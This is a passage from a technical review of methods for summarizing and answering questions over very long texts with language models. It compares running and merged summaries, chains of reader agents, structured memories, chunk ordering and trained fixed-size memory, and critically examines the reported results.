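Chang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens. They chose recent books so that the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4 summarized each book both ways, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and a summary limit of 1,200 tokens. Four annotators with proofreading experience covered 25 books each. They read only the summaries, highlighted anything confusing and wrote questions about it.

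The annotators marked 840 errors in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When they checked one another's work, they agreed with 79.7% of the marks. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Error | Meaning | Running | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without needed explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
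| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The wording is ambiguous or ungrammatical | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Omissions make up about two thirds of the errors in the running summaries and more than half of those in the merged ones. Merging produced fewer errors of every type except inconsistency. That exception is probably due to chance, since the rates imply only 30 to 40 inconsistencies for each method.

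An omission in this sense is something the summary mentions but does not explain, such as "a mysterious man". A summary of the left-luggage story would contain an omission if it referred to "the passenger with the bandaged hand" without saying who that was, but it would lose no points for leaving out the arrest altogether.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 do the annotators' job, which let them test more models. The resulting score, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences without an error.

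| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Running | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 67.0 | 84.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 78.6 | 91.1 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.9 | 90.3 |

They attribute the gap to updating being harder than merging, because an update requires choosing what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. The smallest model, LLaMA 2 7B, could not do updates. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the limit, then failed to compress the summary when instructed. Compression may also explain many of the entity omissions, since it can easily remove the sentence that introduces a character but keep a later mention.

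The results for Claude 2 support this explanation. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, an average book needs two updates instead of about 92. At that size, the running summaries became as coherent as the merged ones, whose coherence barely changed.

Readers wanted detail as well as coherence. When the annotators compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged summary's in 11%. They preferred the merged summary's structure by 59% to 35%, but preferred it overall by only 54% to 44%.

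A coherent summary could still omit important parts of the book. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2 scored above 90 for coherence with both methods, but it left out the first generation's entire story in *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family. Summaries from every configuration also contained factual errors. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness because existing ways to measure it did not work on such long sources.

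### What the summaries keep

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, compared the methods on content. Models wrote profiles of the main characters in 126 novels from 2022 and 2023. Llama 3 70B then rated how well each profile agreed with an expert's, from 1 to 5. As a second test, GPT-4 Turbo used the profiles to answer multiple-choice questions about why the characters made particular decisions. For 47 shorter novels, a model could also read the whole book in one call. These are the results for profiles by GPT-4 Turbo:

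| Novels and method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Motive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 126, running | 3.72 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 3.87 | 57.8% |
| All 126, merged | 3.81 | 3.48 | 3.36 | 4.23 | 53.7% |
| 47 shorter, running | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 61.1% |
| 47 shorter, merged | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 51.9% |
| 47 shorter, one call | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 56.8% |

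Merged summaries did better on relationships and personality, while running summaries did better on events and motives. Knowing the events helped with the motive questions. When Yuan and colleagues removed the events from the running profiles, accuracy on those questions fell from 57.8% to 48.5%, while removing any other part hardly changed it. Running summaries may do better on events and motives because they follow the story in order and so keep the links between events.

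That advantage may be specific to GPT-4 Turbo, though. Merging had the higher average profile score for seven of the nine models tested. On the motive questions, each method did better with four models, and they tied on the other.

These models are all several generations old. The tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer ones, although none as strong as today's best. In *BookAsSumQA*, Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B summarize 30 books in up to 300 tokens each, focusing on a theme such as romance or crime. They scored each summary by how well a model could answer questions from it. Merged summaries scored higher than running summaries with both models, but only by about half a point in word overlap with the correct answers (22.5 to 21.9 for GPT-4o mini).

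Book length mattered more than the choice of method. With GPT-4o mini, the score for merging fell from 25.7 on books under 20,000 words to 20.5 on books over 200,000. A system that retrieved passages from the text instead scored lower than merging on the short books and about the same on the long ones. The books were out of copyright, so the models may have learned some answers in training.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a running summary on a newer model. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each of 338 scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. A model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gained a point for a correct answer, lost a third of a point for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

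The paper supported 98% of the claims in the summaries. But the summaries earned only 31% of the possible points, because the model declined to answer 68% of the questions. When the model had to answer, every method scored between 88% and 94%, since a model that knows a paper's topic can often rule out the wrong answers. A test that forces an answer can therefore make a summary look far more complete than it is.

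Jeong and colleagues also found that the model added 49.8% of the claims in the first five chunks to its summary, but only 15.4% of those in chunks 21 to 25. They explain that the model avoided overwriting existing content once the summary was full. Avoiding overwriting did not protect the early material either, since answers to questions about technical details from chunks 3 to 7 scored just 17%.

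Increasing the summary limit to 2,000 tokens raised the score to 64%, so the summary's size was part of the problem. Better choices about what to keep helped just as much. Jeong and colleagues trained the model with rewards for keeping information that helps answer questions, and it reached 66% within the original 500 tokens. Its summaries contained 54 supported claims on average, up from 33, and were about as faithful as before. But the trained model still kept only 27% of the claims in the last chunks.

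Summarizing only the latest part of a long conversation poses a related difficulty. Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, argue that neither running nor merged summaries suit this task, because repeated updates weaken early context and merging favors the overall picture over the detail that explains a particular remark. In their comparison, retrieving earlier turns worked better than summarizing them. They score separately whether the memory contains the missing fact and whether the final summary uses it. A test of the final summary alone may not catch a model that fills a gap with a plausible guess.

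### Merging with the source text at hand

A merge normally uses only the summaries, so they can't be checked against the original text. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave passages from the original to Llama 3.1 at each merge. One version used the passages to support the summaries, and the other used them in place of the summaries. The table shows results for the 70B model on 194 recent books, averaging 133,000 tokens each. The first score measures agreement with the source, and the second measures agreement with an expert's summary. The last column comes from a manual check of the claims in the summaries of one novel.

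| Method | Source | Expert summary | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, with text beyond the window cut off | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Ordinary merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Extracted sentences as support | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Extracted sentences instead of summaries | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |
| Cited passages instead of summaries | 78.4 | 21.8 | not checked |

Adding source passages to the summaries helped, but replacing the summaries with passages made the results worse. Passages take more words than a summary to describe the same event, so fewer events fit. The summaries produced from passages alone often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenery. The gain from adding passages was smaller on 151 sets of court documents, where agreement with expert summaries rose from 48.2 to 49.7.

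Scores for agreement with the source were a poor guide to quality. The method that scored highest by far kept the least of what the experts considered important. The scores did not reliably measure even faithfulness. Replacement with extracted sentences scored slightly higher than ordinary merging, but the manual check found fewer correct claims in its output. One novel is weak evidence, but checking more would take a long time because someone has to read each book.

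For customer-support conversations, writing notes during the conversation may be safer than summarizing it in chunks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared the two on 1,200 conversations, and a model judge rated the notes more truthful and more concise. Filtering out less useful notes shortened the notes by about a quarter but made them slightly less complete.

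### Keeping internal memory between chunks

With an ordinary running summary, the model starts each chunk with nothing but the summary's text. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Reading*, avoid this fresh start by using recurrent models, which have an internal memory of fixed size. If $I_i$ is the summary after chunk $C_i$ and $M_i$ is the internal memory, the update becomes

$$(I_i, M_i) = f(C_i, M_{i-1}).$$

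The model still writes a summary after each chunk, but the internal memory carries it over instead of the program pasting it into the next request. Each summary restates the task, lists the clues so far, gives reasons for any changes and ends with a decision to continue or stop.

In one example, the model must find the population of the city where the footballer Foeke Booy was born. The first chunk gives the population of Leeuwarden, but only the second shows that Booy was born there. The model had noted the population as a possible clue before it read the second chunk.

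Liu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, to read in different ways. They tested them on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Their recurrent version is a sliding-window model whose internal memory covers the last 4,096 tokens.

| Model and way of reading | All tasks | Questions on several documents | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, whole text at once | 47.4 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
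| Standard, summary passed as text | 48.4 | 42.2 | 21.9 |
| Sliding-window, whole text at once | 41.7 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| Sliding-window, internal memory kept | 51.0 | 47.7 | 26.3 |

Reading in chunks while keeping the internal memory gave the best average, mainly because of higher scores on the questions. On summarization, both models did best when they read everything at once. Passing the summary as text did worst, eight points below a single reading by the same model.

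The method also worked far beyond the 32,000 tokens used in training. When the models had to find a hidden fact in 256,000 tokens, the sliding-window model scored 99.6%, and the standard model with a re-fed summary scored 67.2%. But RWKV-7, a recurrent model with a different kind of memory, fell to 1.9% at that length.

The sliding-window model still needs a running summary to succeed, because its memory covers only the last few thousand tokens. An early clue survives mainly because the model copies it into each new summary. When Liu and colleagues used a window of 512 tokens and chunks of 2,048, the previous summary dropped out of the window before the model could write the next one, and accuracy fell to zero.

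## Chains of agents that pass messages

The running summaries in the previous section had to be useful for any question. If the readers are given the question at the start, each can look for what might help answer it, and its summary becomes a message to the next reader. *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple system of this kind, which several later papers use as their baseline.

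### How the chain works

The chain follows the general formula from the first section, $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, c_t, q)$, where the state $m_t$ is the message that reader $t$ passes on. The starting message is empty, and the manager receives only the last message and the question.

The reader's prompt contains the chunk, the previous message (labeled as a summary of the earlier text), the question, and instructions to write a summary that covers both the chunk and the earlier text and includes evidence for answering the question. The manager's prompt contains instructions to answer from a summary because the source was too long. The same model is both reader and manager, with no extra training. In the main experiments, it had a window of 8,000 tokens and could write messages of up to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for Gemini Ultra.

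For tasks without a question, such as summarizing a report, the agents are prompted to write a relatively long summary. The chain is then a running summary with one extra call at the end. For code completion, the messages describe the functions and classes seen so far.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that cutting a text of $n$ tokens into chunks for a window of $k$ tokens makes the work of attention when reading grow as $nk$ instead of $n^2$. With 100,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, attention relates about 400 million pairs of tokens instead of 5 billion. The work of writing output grows at the same rate for the chain as for a single model that reads the whole text, because the chain writes $n/k$ times as many tokens but each attends to only $k$ tokens of input.

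This count covers only attention, and the rest of a model's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The count also leaves out waiting time. Each of the 13 readers in this example must finish its message before the next can start.

### One question, three messages

In an example from HotpotQA, the question is which celestial body was the primary destination of space missions that Gary L. Bennett took part in. The correct answer is the Sun. Three readers passed along the following information.

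| Reader | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bennett is a scientist and engineer who worked on the Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses missions, on space power and propulsion, and on planetary protection. Bennett has many awards and is a leading expert in planetary protection. | |
| 2 | Two of the awards are the NASA Exceptional Service Medal and the COSPAR Distinguished Service Award. | Bennett's standing as a leading expert |
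| 3 | Ulysses, launched in 1990, explored the Sun's polar regions and sent back data on its magnetic field, the solar wind and dust. | All the awards, and the aim of preventing contamination |

The manager answered "Sun". A system that retrieved the passages most similar to the question answered "Mars".

The readers had to pass on only the name Ulysses. Nothing in the first chunk showed which mission would matter, so the first reader kept all three, and the list was still in the message after two rewrites. The names of the awards appeared in just one message, but losing them did no harm here.

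The wording also became stronger with each message. In the first, Bennett "has contributed to" the missions, in the second Bennett made "significant contributions", and in the third Bennett played "a pivotal role". None of the messages contains a new fact about Bennett's work that would justify the change. The manager's answer also depended partly on luck, because the last message gave a destination only for Ulysses. Galileo went to Jupiter, so the answer could have been different if a chunk had described that mission instead.

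Readers with room to spare may leave the earlier message unchanged. In an example about a meeting on the design of a remote control, the second reader copied the first message word for word and added three sentences, and the manager copied the result as the final summary. This summary scored 21.38 for word overlap with the reference summary, compared with 16.54 for a summary based on retrieved passages. But only the retrieval summary mentioned speech recognition and an LCD display, which were both in the reference.

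### The original results

Zhang and colleagues compared the chain with four other methods. The first was a single call on as much of the text as would fit, and the second was retrieval. In the third, independent readers each answered from their own chunk and then voted. In the fourth, which they call hierarchical, each independent reader decided whether its chunk was useful and, if so, sent a message to a manager.

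The table shows results for text-bison, a Google model with a window of 8,000 tokens. QuALITY scores are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and the others are F1 scores. The last three rows are variants of the chain.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | Qasper | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of readers | 2.35 | 2.88 | 12.45 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| One call, text cut to fit | 45.57 | 26.87 | 11.96 | 26.56 | 61.86 |
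| Retrieval | 51.91 | 33.83 | 14.20 | 27.20 | 55.28 |
| Independent readers, vote | 42.96 | 26.66 | 11.27 | 26.78 | 59.30 |
| Independent readers, manager | 50.62 | 29.40 | 17.04 | 31.39 | 64.20 |
| Chain | 53.62 | 37.09 | 25.26 | 37.17 | 65.42 |
| Chain without a manager | 48.58 | 26.79 | 20.80 | 29.66 | 58.80 |
| Chain, last chunk first | 51.83 | 29.77 | 21.57 | 36.60 | 62.80 |
| Chain, random order | 56.05 | 34.55 | 23.60 | 37.42 | 64.60 |

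The standard chain beat all four other methods on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead over the independent readers to communication between agents, since a reader working alone has information only from its own chunk.

Without the manager, the last reader had to answer while still reading its own chunk, and the MuSiQue score fell to 26.79, about the same as for voting or for a single call on part of the text. Results also got worse when the manager received every message instead of only the last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the messages, but give no figures.

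### How much of the gain comes from passing messages

Most of these texts were too short to test a long chain. The average on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, was 1.12 readers per paper. Since every paper needs at least one reader, at most 12% of the papers can have had more than one, and in the rest nothing passed from one reader to another.

The chain nevertheless beat a single call on Qasper by more than 10 points. Most of that gain must come from using one call to collect the evidence and another to answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the manager, about 7.5 points of the gain disappeared.

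The comparison with independent readers has a similar problem. When a paper fits in one chunk, the chain and the hierarchical system both consist of one reader and one manager. The chain still scored 5.8 points higher on Qasper, probably because the prompts differed, for example in the instruction to decide first whether a chunk is useful. Prompt differences may also explain part of the 7.7-point lead on MuSiQue.

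NarrativeQA is a better test, because its novels and film scripts were split among 12.45 readers on average. The chain scored 8.2 points higher than the independent readers on it, which is the best evidence in the paper that messages help. The chain's larger lead over a single call is weaker evidence, because that call saw only a small part of each text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude 3 models, whose 200,000-token windows could hold most of the books whole. On the NarrativeQA texts that fit, Claude 3 Opus had an F1 score of 7.23 in one call and 24.38 as a chain with 8,000-token windows. The 7.23 is suspiciously low, since the weaker text-bison scored 11.96 after reading 8,000 tokens. F1 penalizes long answers when the correct answer is short, so the low score may partly reflect how Opus phrased its answers.

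On BookSum, a set of book summaries that needed 18.63 readers on average, the same model's score rose from 14.00 to 17.47. Shorter inputs alone could explain this gain, even if the messages did not help. Xu and colleagues found that independent readers and a manager beat one 128,000-token call on five of six tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no results for independent readers with Claude 3, so it is unclear from their data whether the gain came from shorter inputs or from messages.

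Joo, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Agents*, reran the chain with two newer models and got much less favorable results. They compared it with a single call, cutting the middle out of any text too long for the window. Both methods had 8,000-token windows.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, one call | Llama 3.1 8B, chain | Qwen3 8B, one call | Qwen3 8B, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.82 | 46.64 | 55.28 | 52.45 |
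| MuSiQue | 37.35 | 24.67 | 30.47 | 24.43 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.06 | 56.43 | 47.44 | 63.33 |
| NarrativeQA | 34.82 | 28.53 | 19.09 | 22.35 |
| Qasper | 48.25 | 66.81 | 69.67 | 57.12 |
| MultiFieldQA | 58.44 | 53.38 | 48.37 | 49.20 |
| Average | 48.12 | 46.08 | 45.05 | 44.81 |

On average, the chain did slightly worse than a call that skipped part of the text. It did clearly worse on MuSiQue, where the original paper had found a large gain. On Qasper, it raised Llama's score by 18.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 12.6. Passing messages can hardly explain these changes, since half of the Qasper papers have fewer than 4,600 tokens. How each model handles the prompts seems to matter at least as much as the chain. Joo and colleagues were proposing a rival system and used generic prompts, so the chain may be able to do better than it did in their tests.

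Their own system, Graph of Agents, sorts the chunks into four groups by similarity and runs a separate chain in each group. The manager receives the last message from every group. A MuSiQue text has at most about 16,000 tokens, or two or three chunks at this window size, so a group is very unlikely to have held more than one chunk. In that case, the agents read their chunks almost independently. The system beat the single chain by 31.40 to 24.67 with Llama and by 36.75 to 24.43 with Qwen. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset.

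### Can independent readers answer two-hop questions?

Zhang and colleagues also argue from principle that a reader working independently cannot answer the second part of a two-hop question when another reader holds the answer to the first. The street question from the left-luggage story is an example.

This argument is too strong even for one round of reading, because independent readers can report every plausible candidate and leave the manager to combine the reports. In the Bennett example, a reader that knew the question could report that Ulysses explored the Sun without knowing that Bennett had worked on Ulysses. The argument holds only if there are too many candidates to report.

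With several rounds, it no longer holds at all. The manager can ask for one fact per round, so $k$ rounds are enough for $k$ facts. *Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type, LongAgent, in which a leader breaks up the question and discusses it with the readers over several turns.

The chain makes only one pass in one direction, so on two-hop questions it has an advantage over a single round of independent reading only when it reads the fact needed first before the other one.

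### Replacing messages with a structured memory

*COSMIR* (Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues, 2025) examines where chains lose facts. Its main example comes from a copy of *Great Expectations* with the names changed, which makes it harder for a model to answer from its training. The question is where Kiara and Carter first met before they became roommates in Nigeria. In the first chunk, Kiara fights a "pale young gentleman" in the garden of Miss Kiley's house. This is a case of late relevance, like the ticket question, because only a much later chunk reveals that the gentleman was Carter.

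The chain failed in different ways on different runs:

- In one run, the first message covered Kiara's family, an escaped convict and Miss Kiley, but not the fight. It noted that the chunk did not mention Carter. This was a failure of capture.
- In another run, the first message included the fight, but the second reader dropped it while adding a benefactor who wanted Kiara brought up as a gentleman. This was a failure of retention.

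These messages used only a few hundred of the 8,000 tokens allowed, so lack of space was not the problem. Gupta and colleagues observe that models tend to write very short summaries and leave most of the allowance unused.

In another example, the chain missed a plainly relevant detail. The question was how a character called Marianne died, and the sixth chunk describes a fatal fall when a horse refused to jump a fence. But the message gave grief as the cause and added that the text contained no explicit details of the death.

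COSMIR replaces the free-form message with a memory that has separate fields for open questions, gathered facts, inferred facts and the answer. Before reading starts, a planner turns the original question into several others, some deliberately broad. In the Kiara case, one question asks about all of Kiara's encounters before she and the gentleman became roommates. This gives the first reader a reason to record the fight while the gentleman is still a stranger.

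Each chunk then goes through three model calls:

1. *Extract* adds facts from the chunk that bear on the original question or the open ones.
2. *Infer* combines facts in the memory. Once it knows that Carter was the gentleman, it can conclude that the two met at Miss Kiley's house.
3. *Refine* removes answered questions and adds new ones for later readers.

After the last chunk, the manager answers from the memory. Gupta and colleagues compared COSMIR with a chain, both using 64,000-token chunks, and with a single call on a text cut to 128,000 tokens. The multiple-choice column shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other columns show word overlap with the correct answer.

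| Model and method | Open questions on novels | Multiple choice on novels | NarrativeQA, texts over 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one call | 36.05 | 70.31 | 28.87 |
| GPT-4.1, chain | 47.62 | 86.03 | 35.27 |
| GPT-4.1, COSMIR | 50.74 | 87.33 | 37.58 |
| Qwen3-14B, one call | 35.99 | 56.33 | 27.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain | 38.12 | 65.07 | 29.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, COSMIR | 40.76 | 65.93 | 31.14 |
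| COSMIR, Qwen3-14B for *Extract*, GPT-4.1 for the rest | 42.81 | 65.50 | 32.37 |

COSMIR did better than the chain in every comparison, including those with GPT-4.1 mini. The gains were 1.6 to 3.1 points on open questions and 0.9 to 1.7 points on multiple choice. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice gains were smaller because the answer options already indicate what to look for.

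These gains are modest for a system that makes three times as many calls. The paper does not test a chain that makes the same number of calls, such as one that runs three times and chooses among the answers. COSMIR also adds the planner, the memory format and the three-step reading together, so it is unclear which of them helps. Most of the gain may come from the broad questions, which a planner could also give to an ordinary chain.

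In the last row of the table, replacing Qwen3-14B with GPT-4.1 everywhere except in *Extract* closed only about a fifth of the gap between the two models on open questions, and none of it on multiple-choice questions. The system still fails when a reader misses a fact, because better reasoning afterwards rarely makes up for it.

When the gathered facts exceed their size limit, COSMIR deletes the oldest ones first. This rule works poorly for facts that only become relevant later, such as Kiara's fight, which would be among the first deleted. The rule may have mattered little in these tests, where a text of 256,000 tokens made only four chunks, but it could seriously hurt results in a chain of a hundred readers.

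### Changing the reading order

The order of the chunks affects what a chain keeps, because what each model selects from its chunk depends on the message it receives. In the original experiments, reading from the first chunk to the last usually worked best. On MuSiQue, this order scored 37.09, compared with 34.55 for a random order and 29.77 for reading backwards. It isn't obvious why reversing the chunks lowered the score so much, since MuSiQue's texts are separate passages put together for the test.

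On HotpotQA, reading the chunks in random order scored higher than reading them in their natural order, 56.05 to 53.62, but the difference may well be due to chance. Most of these texts had two or three chunks, and two chunks can only be read forwards or backwards. For two-chunk texts, a random order should therefore score about halfway between the forward and backward orders, but the overall score for random order was higher than both.

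Zhang and colleagues also ran the chain five times and picked one result, either by having a model judge the results or by scoring them against the correct answer and taking the best. The second method cannot be used in practice, but it shows how often at least one run did well.

| Runs and selection | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, natural order | 53.62 | 37.09 | 25.26 |
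| Five runs, natural order, model as judge | 57.17 | 38.82 | 21.58 |
| Five runs, random orders, model as judge | 59.17 | 42.37 | 25.47 |
| Five runs, natural order, answer known | 67.07 | 55.74 | 39.89 |
| Five runs, random orders, answer known | 75.73 | 60.16 | 39.58 |

The best of five random orders scored far above a single run, but most of that gain came from having five tries. Repeating the natural order five times raised the MuSiQue score from 37.09 to 55.74, and varying the order added only 4.4 points more. On NarrativeQA, which had by far the longest chains in this table, varying the order added nothing.

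Tree of Agents uses different reading orders more systematically. Each reader first shares its findings, then chooses other chunks to read and tries them in every possible order. Yu and colleagues report that the same reader can reach different answers depending on the order. Five extra chunks have 120 possible orders, which would take 600 readings. Storing results so that orders starting with the same chunks can share them reduces this to 325. The system also abandons an order once a chunk turns out to be useless. At the end, each reader answers from its longest sequence of chunks, and the readers vote.

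Graph of Agents chooses the order of the chunks as it reads. Within each group, it picks the chunk that, together with the summary so far, is most similar to the question. When Joo and colleagues left the summary out of this choice, performance fell sharply. The system beat the ordinary chain on average with both models, but with Qwen3 8B and 8,000-token windows, it scored 15.82 on NarrativeQA and the chain scored 22.35. Reading chunks out of order may hurt performance on continuous stories.

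### Chow-Liu ordering

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, keep the ordinary chain but choose the order of the chunks before the reading starts. They try to place related chunks close together so that a detail is rewritten fewer times before an agent needs it.

The method takes its name from a 1968 result by Chow and Liu about approximating the joint distribution of many variables. Suppose the approximation may link the variables only in a tree, a network without loops. The most accurate tree is then the one with the largest total mutual information between linked variables, where mutual information $I(X_i; X_j)$ measures how much one variable reveals about another:

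$$T^\star = \arg\max_{T} \sum_{(i,j) \in T} I(X_i; X_j).$$

Here the variables are chunks. Their mutual information is hard to estimate, so Gupta, Singh and colleagues use a substitute. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures the chunks' similarity. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of chunks.
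2. Build the tree with the largest total similarity. One way is to add the strongest links first and skip any link that would close a loop.
3. Start from the chunk most similar to the question.
4. Read that chunk's neighbors in the tree, then their neighbors, and so on (a breadth-first order).

In the left-luggage story, suppose the similarity is 0.8 between chunks 1 and 4, 0.7 between 2 and 3, 0.6 between 1 and 2, 0.5 between 3 and 4, and lower for the other pairs. The tree then links 1 with 4, 2 with 3, and 1 with 2. The ticket question names Ruth Amsel, so reading starts at chunk 4 and continues with 1, 2 and 3. This order removes the late relevance, because the reader of chunk 1 has already been told that Amsel is the passenger with the bandaged hand and can note that this passenger is going to Ghent.

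The experiments used chunks and messages of up to 8,000 tokens. They compared the tree order with the document's own order and with an order that puts the chunks most similar to the question first.

| Test | Model | Document order | Most similar first | Tree order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice on novels | Qwen3-14B | 24.89 | 26.20 | 30.26 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 65.22 | 67.39 | 70.29 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 82.84 | 84.33 | 85.07 |
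| Open questions on novels | Qwen3-14B | 41.43 | 42.25 | 44.12 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 51.94 | 47.96 | 54.35 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 59.03 | 58.56 | 60.68 |
| NarrativeQA | Qwen3-14B | 35.72 | 38.26 | 41.23 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.16 | 50.81 | 52.39 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 57.30 | 55.93 | 58.08 |

The tree order came first in all nine comparisons, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gupta, Singh and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10.68% over document order on multiple choice. About two thirds of that average comes from Qwen3-14B, which started from a very low score. For GPT-4.1 the gain was 2.2 points. On the other two tests, a model scored the answers for relevance using the evaluation tool Ragas, which defines relevance as how directly an answer addresses the question, not whether it is correct.

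The baseline score also varies within the paper. With document order, GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.22 in the main comparison but about 73 in a later one that tried other ways of measuring similarity. Document order does not depend on similarity, so these scores should be about equal. The gap of about 8 points is larger than the 5-point gain from reordering. In the later comparison, the tree order gained 4.7 points over document order with another embedding model. With BM25, a measure based on shared words, it gained only 1.1 points and scored below the most-similar-first order.

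Using a few longer chunks may well help more than putting many short ones in a good order. In *COSMIR*, an ordinary chain of Qwen3-14B readers scored 65.07 on the same multiple-choice test with 64,000-token chunks, compared with 24.89 here with 8,000-token chunks. Other settings also differed, including a limit on how much the model could reason, so chunk size may not explain the whole 40-point gap.

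The method's justification relies on assumptions that real chains do not meet. One is that the memory always keeps everything that later updates and the answer will need. If this were literally true, the order of the chunks would not matter, because the memory would lead to the right answer in any order. Gupta, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is an abstraction and not a guarantee about real models.

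The method also assumes that similarity shows which chunks depend on each other. Each embedding represents 8,000 tokens, so a single sentence about a bandaged hand may barely affect it. A breadth-first order can also separate linked chunks. If the starting chunk has 20 neighbors, the chain reads all 20 before it reaches a chunk linked only to the first of them.

Reading out of order can hide which events came first. The prompts give each reader a chunk, the previous message and the question, but not the chunk's position in the text. If one chunk describes a plan and another describes its cancellation, a reader that learns of the cancellation first may think the plan came later. Numbering the chunks would be an easy fix, but the paper does not test it.

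## Fixed-size memories rewritten at every chunk

The readers in a chain only follow a prompt, and they often write short messages that omit a needed fact or drop it later. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models to pass information on more reliably. In their systems, the state $m_t$ is a fixed-size memory. The update formula is the same as for a chain, but the model learns what to write from its own successes and failures.

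### MemAgent

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters a context window of only 8,000 tokens. Each call has room for 5,000 tokens of text, 1,024 tokens of memory, the question and 1,024 tokens of output. The model is prompted to keep all relevant details from the old memory and add anything new that helps answer the question. Its output replaces the old memory completely. After the last chunk, the same model acts as manager and answers from the question and the memory.

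One question is where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk mentioned Ghost, a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, and the model recorded this as possibly relevant. The second chunk contained nothing relevant. From the third, the model recorded that Adriana Trigiani directed the film and is based in Greenwich Village, and it kept both facts until the end.

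The models learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior in the better attempts more likely. For each question, the model reads the whole text 16 times. Run $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training signal is the difference from the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j.$$

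The same $A_i$ applies to every token the model wrote during the run, from the first memory to the final answer. If 4 of the 16 runs succeed, every step of a successful run gets 0.75 and every step of a failed run gets −0.25. If the model records the right fact at chunk 2 but loses it at chunk 5 and the run fails, both steps get the same penalty. The method relies on averages, since good rewrites turn up more often in successful runs.

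Yu and colleagues first trained on HotpotQA questions padded to about 28,000 tokens, after removing questions that the models could answer without the text. The second stage added harder questions on texts of up to 60,000 tokens. A training text therefore had at most about 12 chunks, while the longest test text, at 3.5 million tokens, had about 700. The table gives accuracy in percent on padded HotpotQA questions.

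| Method | 7K | 112K | 448K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, one call | 75.00 | 44.53 | 10.94 | 2.34 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B, eight retrieved articles | 78.12 | 76.56 | 77.34 | 74.22 | 64.84 |
| MemAgent 7B | 81.25 | 79.69 | 76.56 | 74.22 | 71.88 |
| MemAgent 14B | 80.47 | 81.25 | 79.69 | 75.78 | 71.09 |

Accuracy fell by less than ten points while the length grew 500-fold. The single call is a weak baseline because it could take in only 120,000 tokens. Retrieval is a stronger baseline, since an untrained model given the eight articles most similar to the question stayed within five points of MemAgent 14B at every length up to 896,000 tokens. Each test used only 128 questions, so gaps of that size could be due to chance. MemAgent's lead is clearer beyond a million tokens.

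On LongBench's question-answering tasks, which have shorter and denser texts, MemAgent 14B averages 51.0 in Yu and colleagues' tests and the best retrieval setup averages 47.3, a lead of 3.7 points. The paper reports the retrieval average as 39.4, which would make the lead 11.6 points, but that figure is the sum of five scores divided by six.

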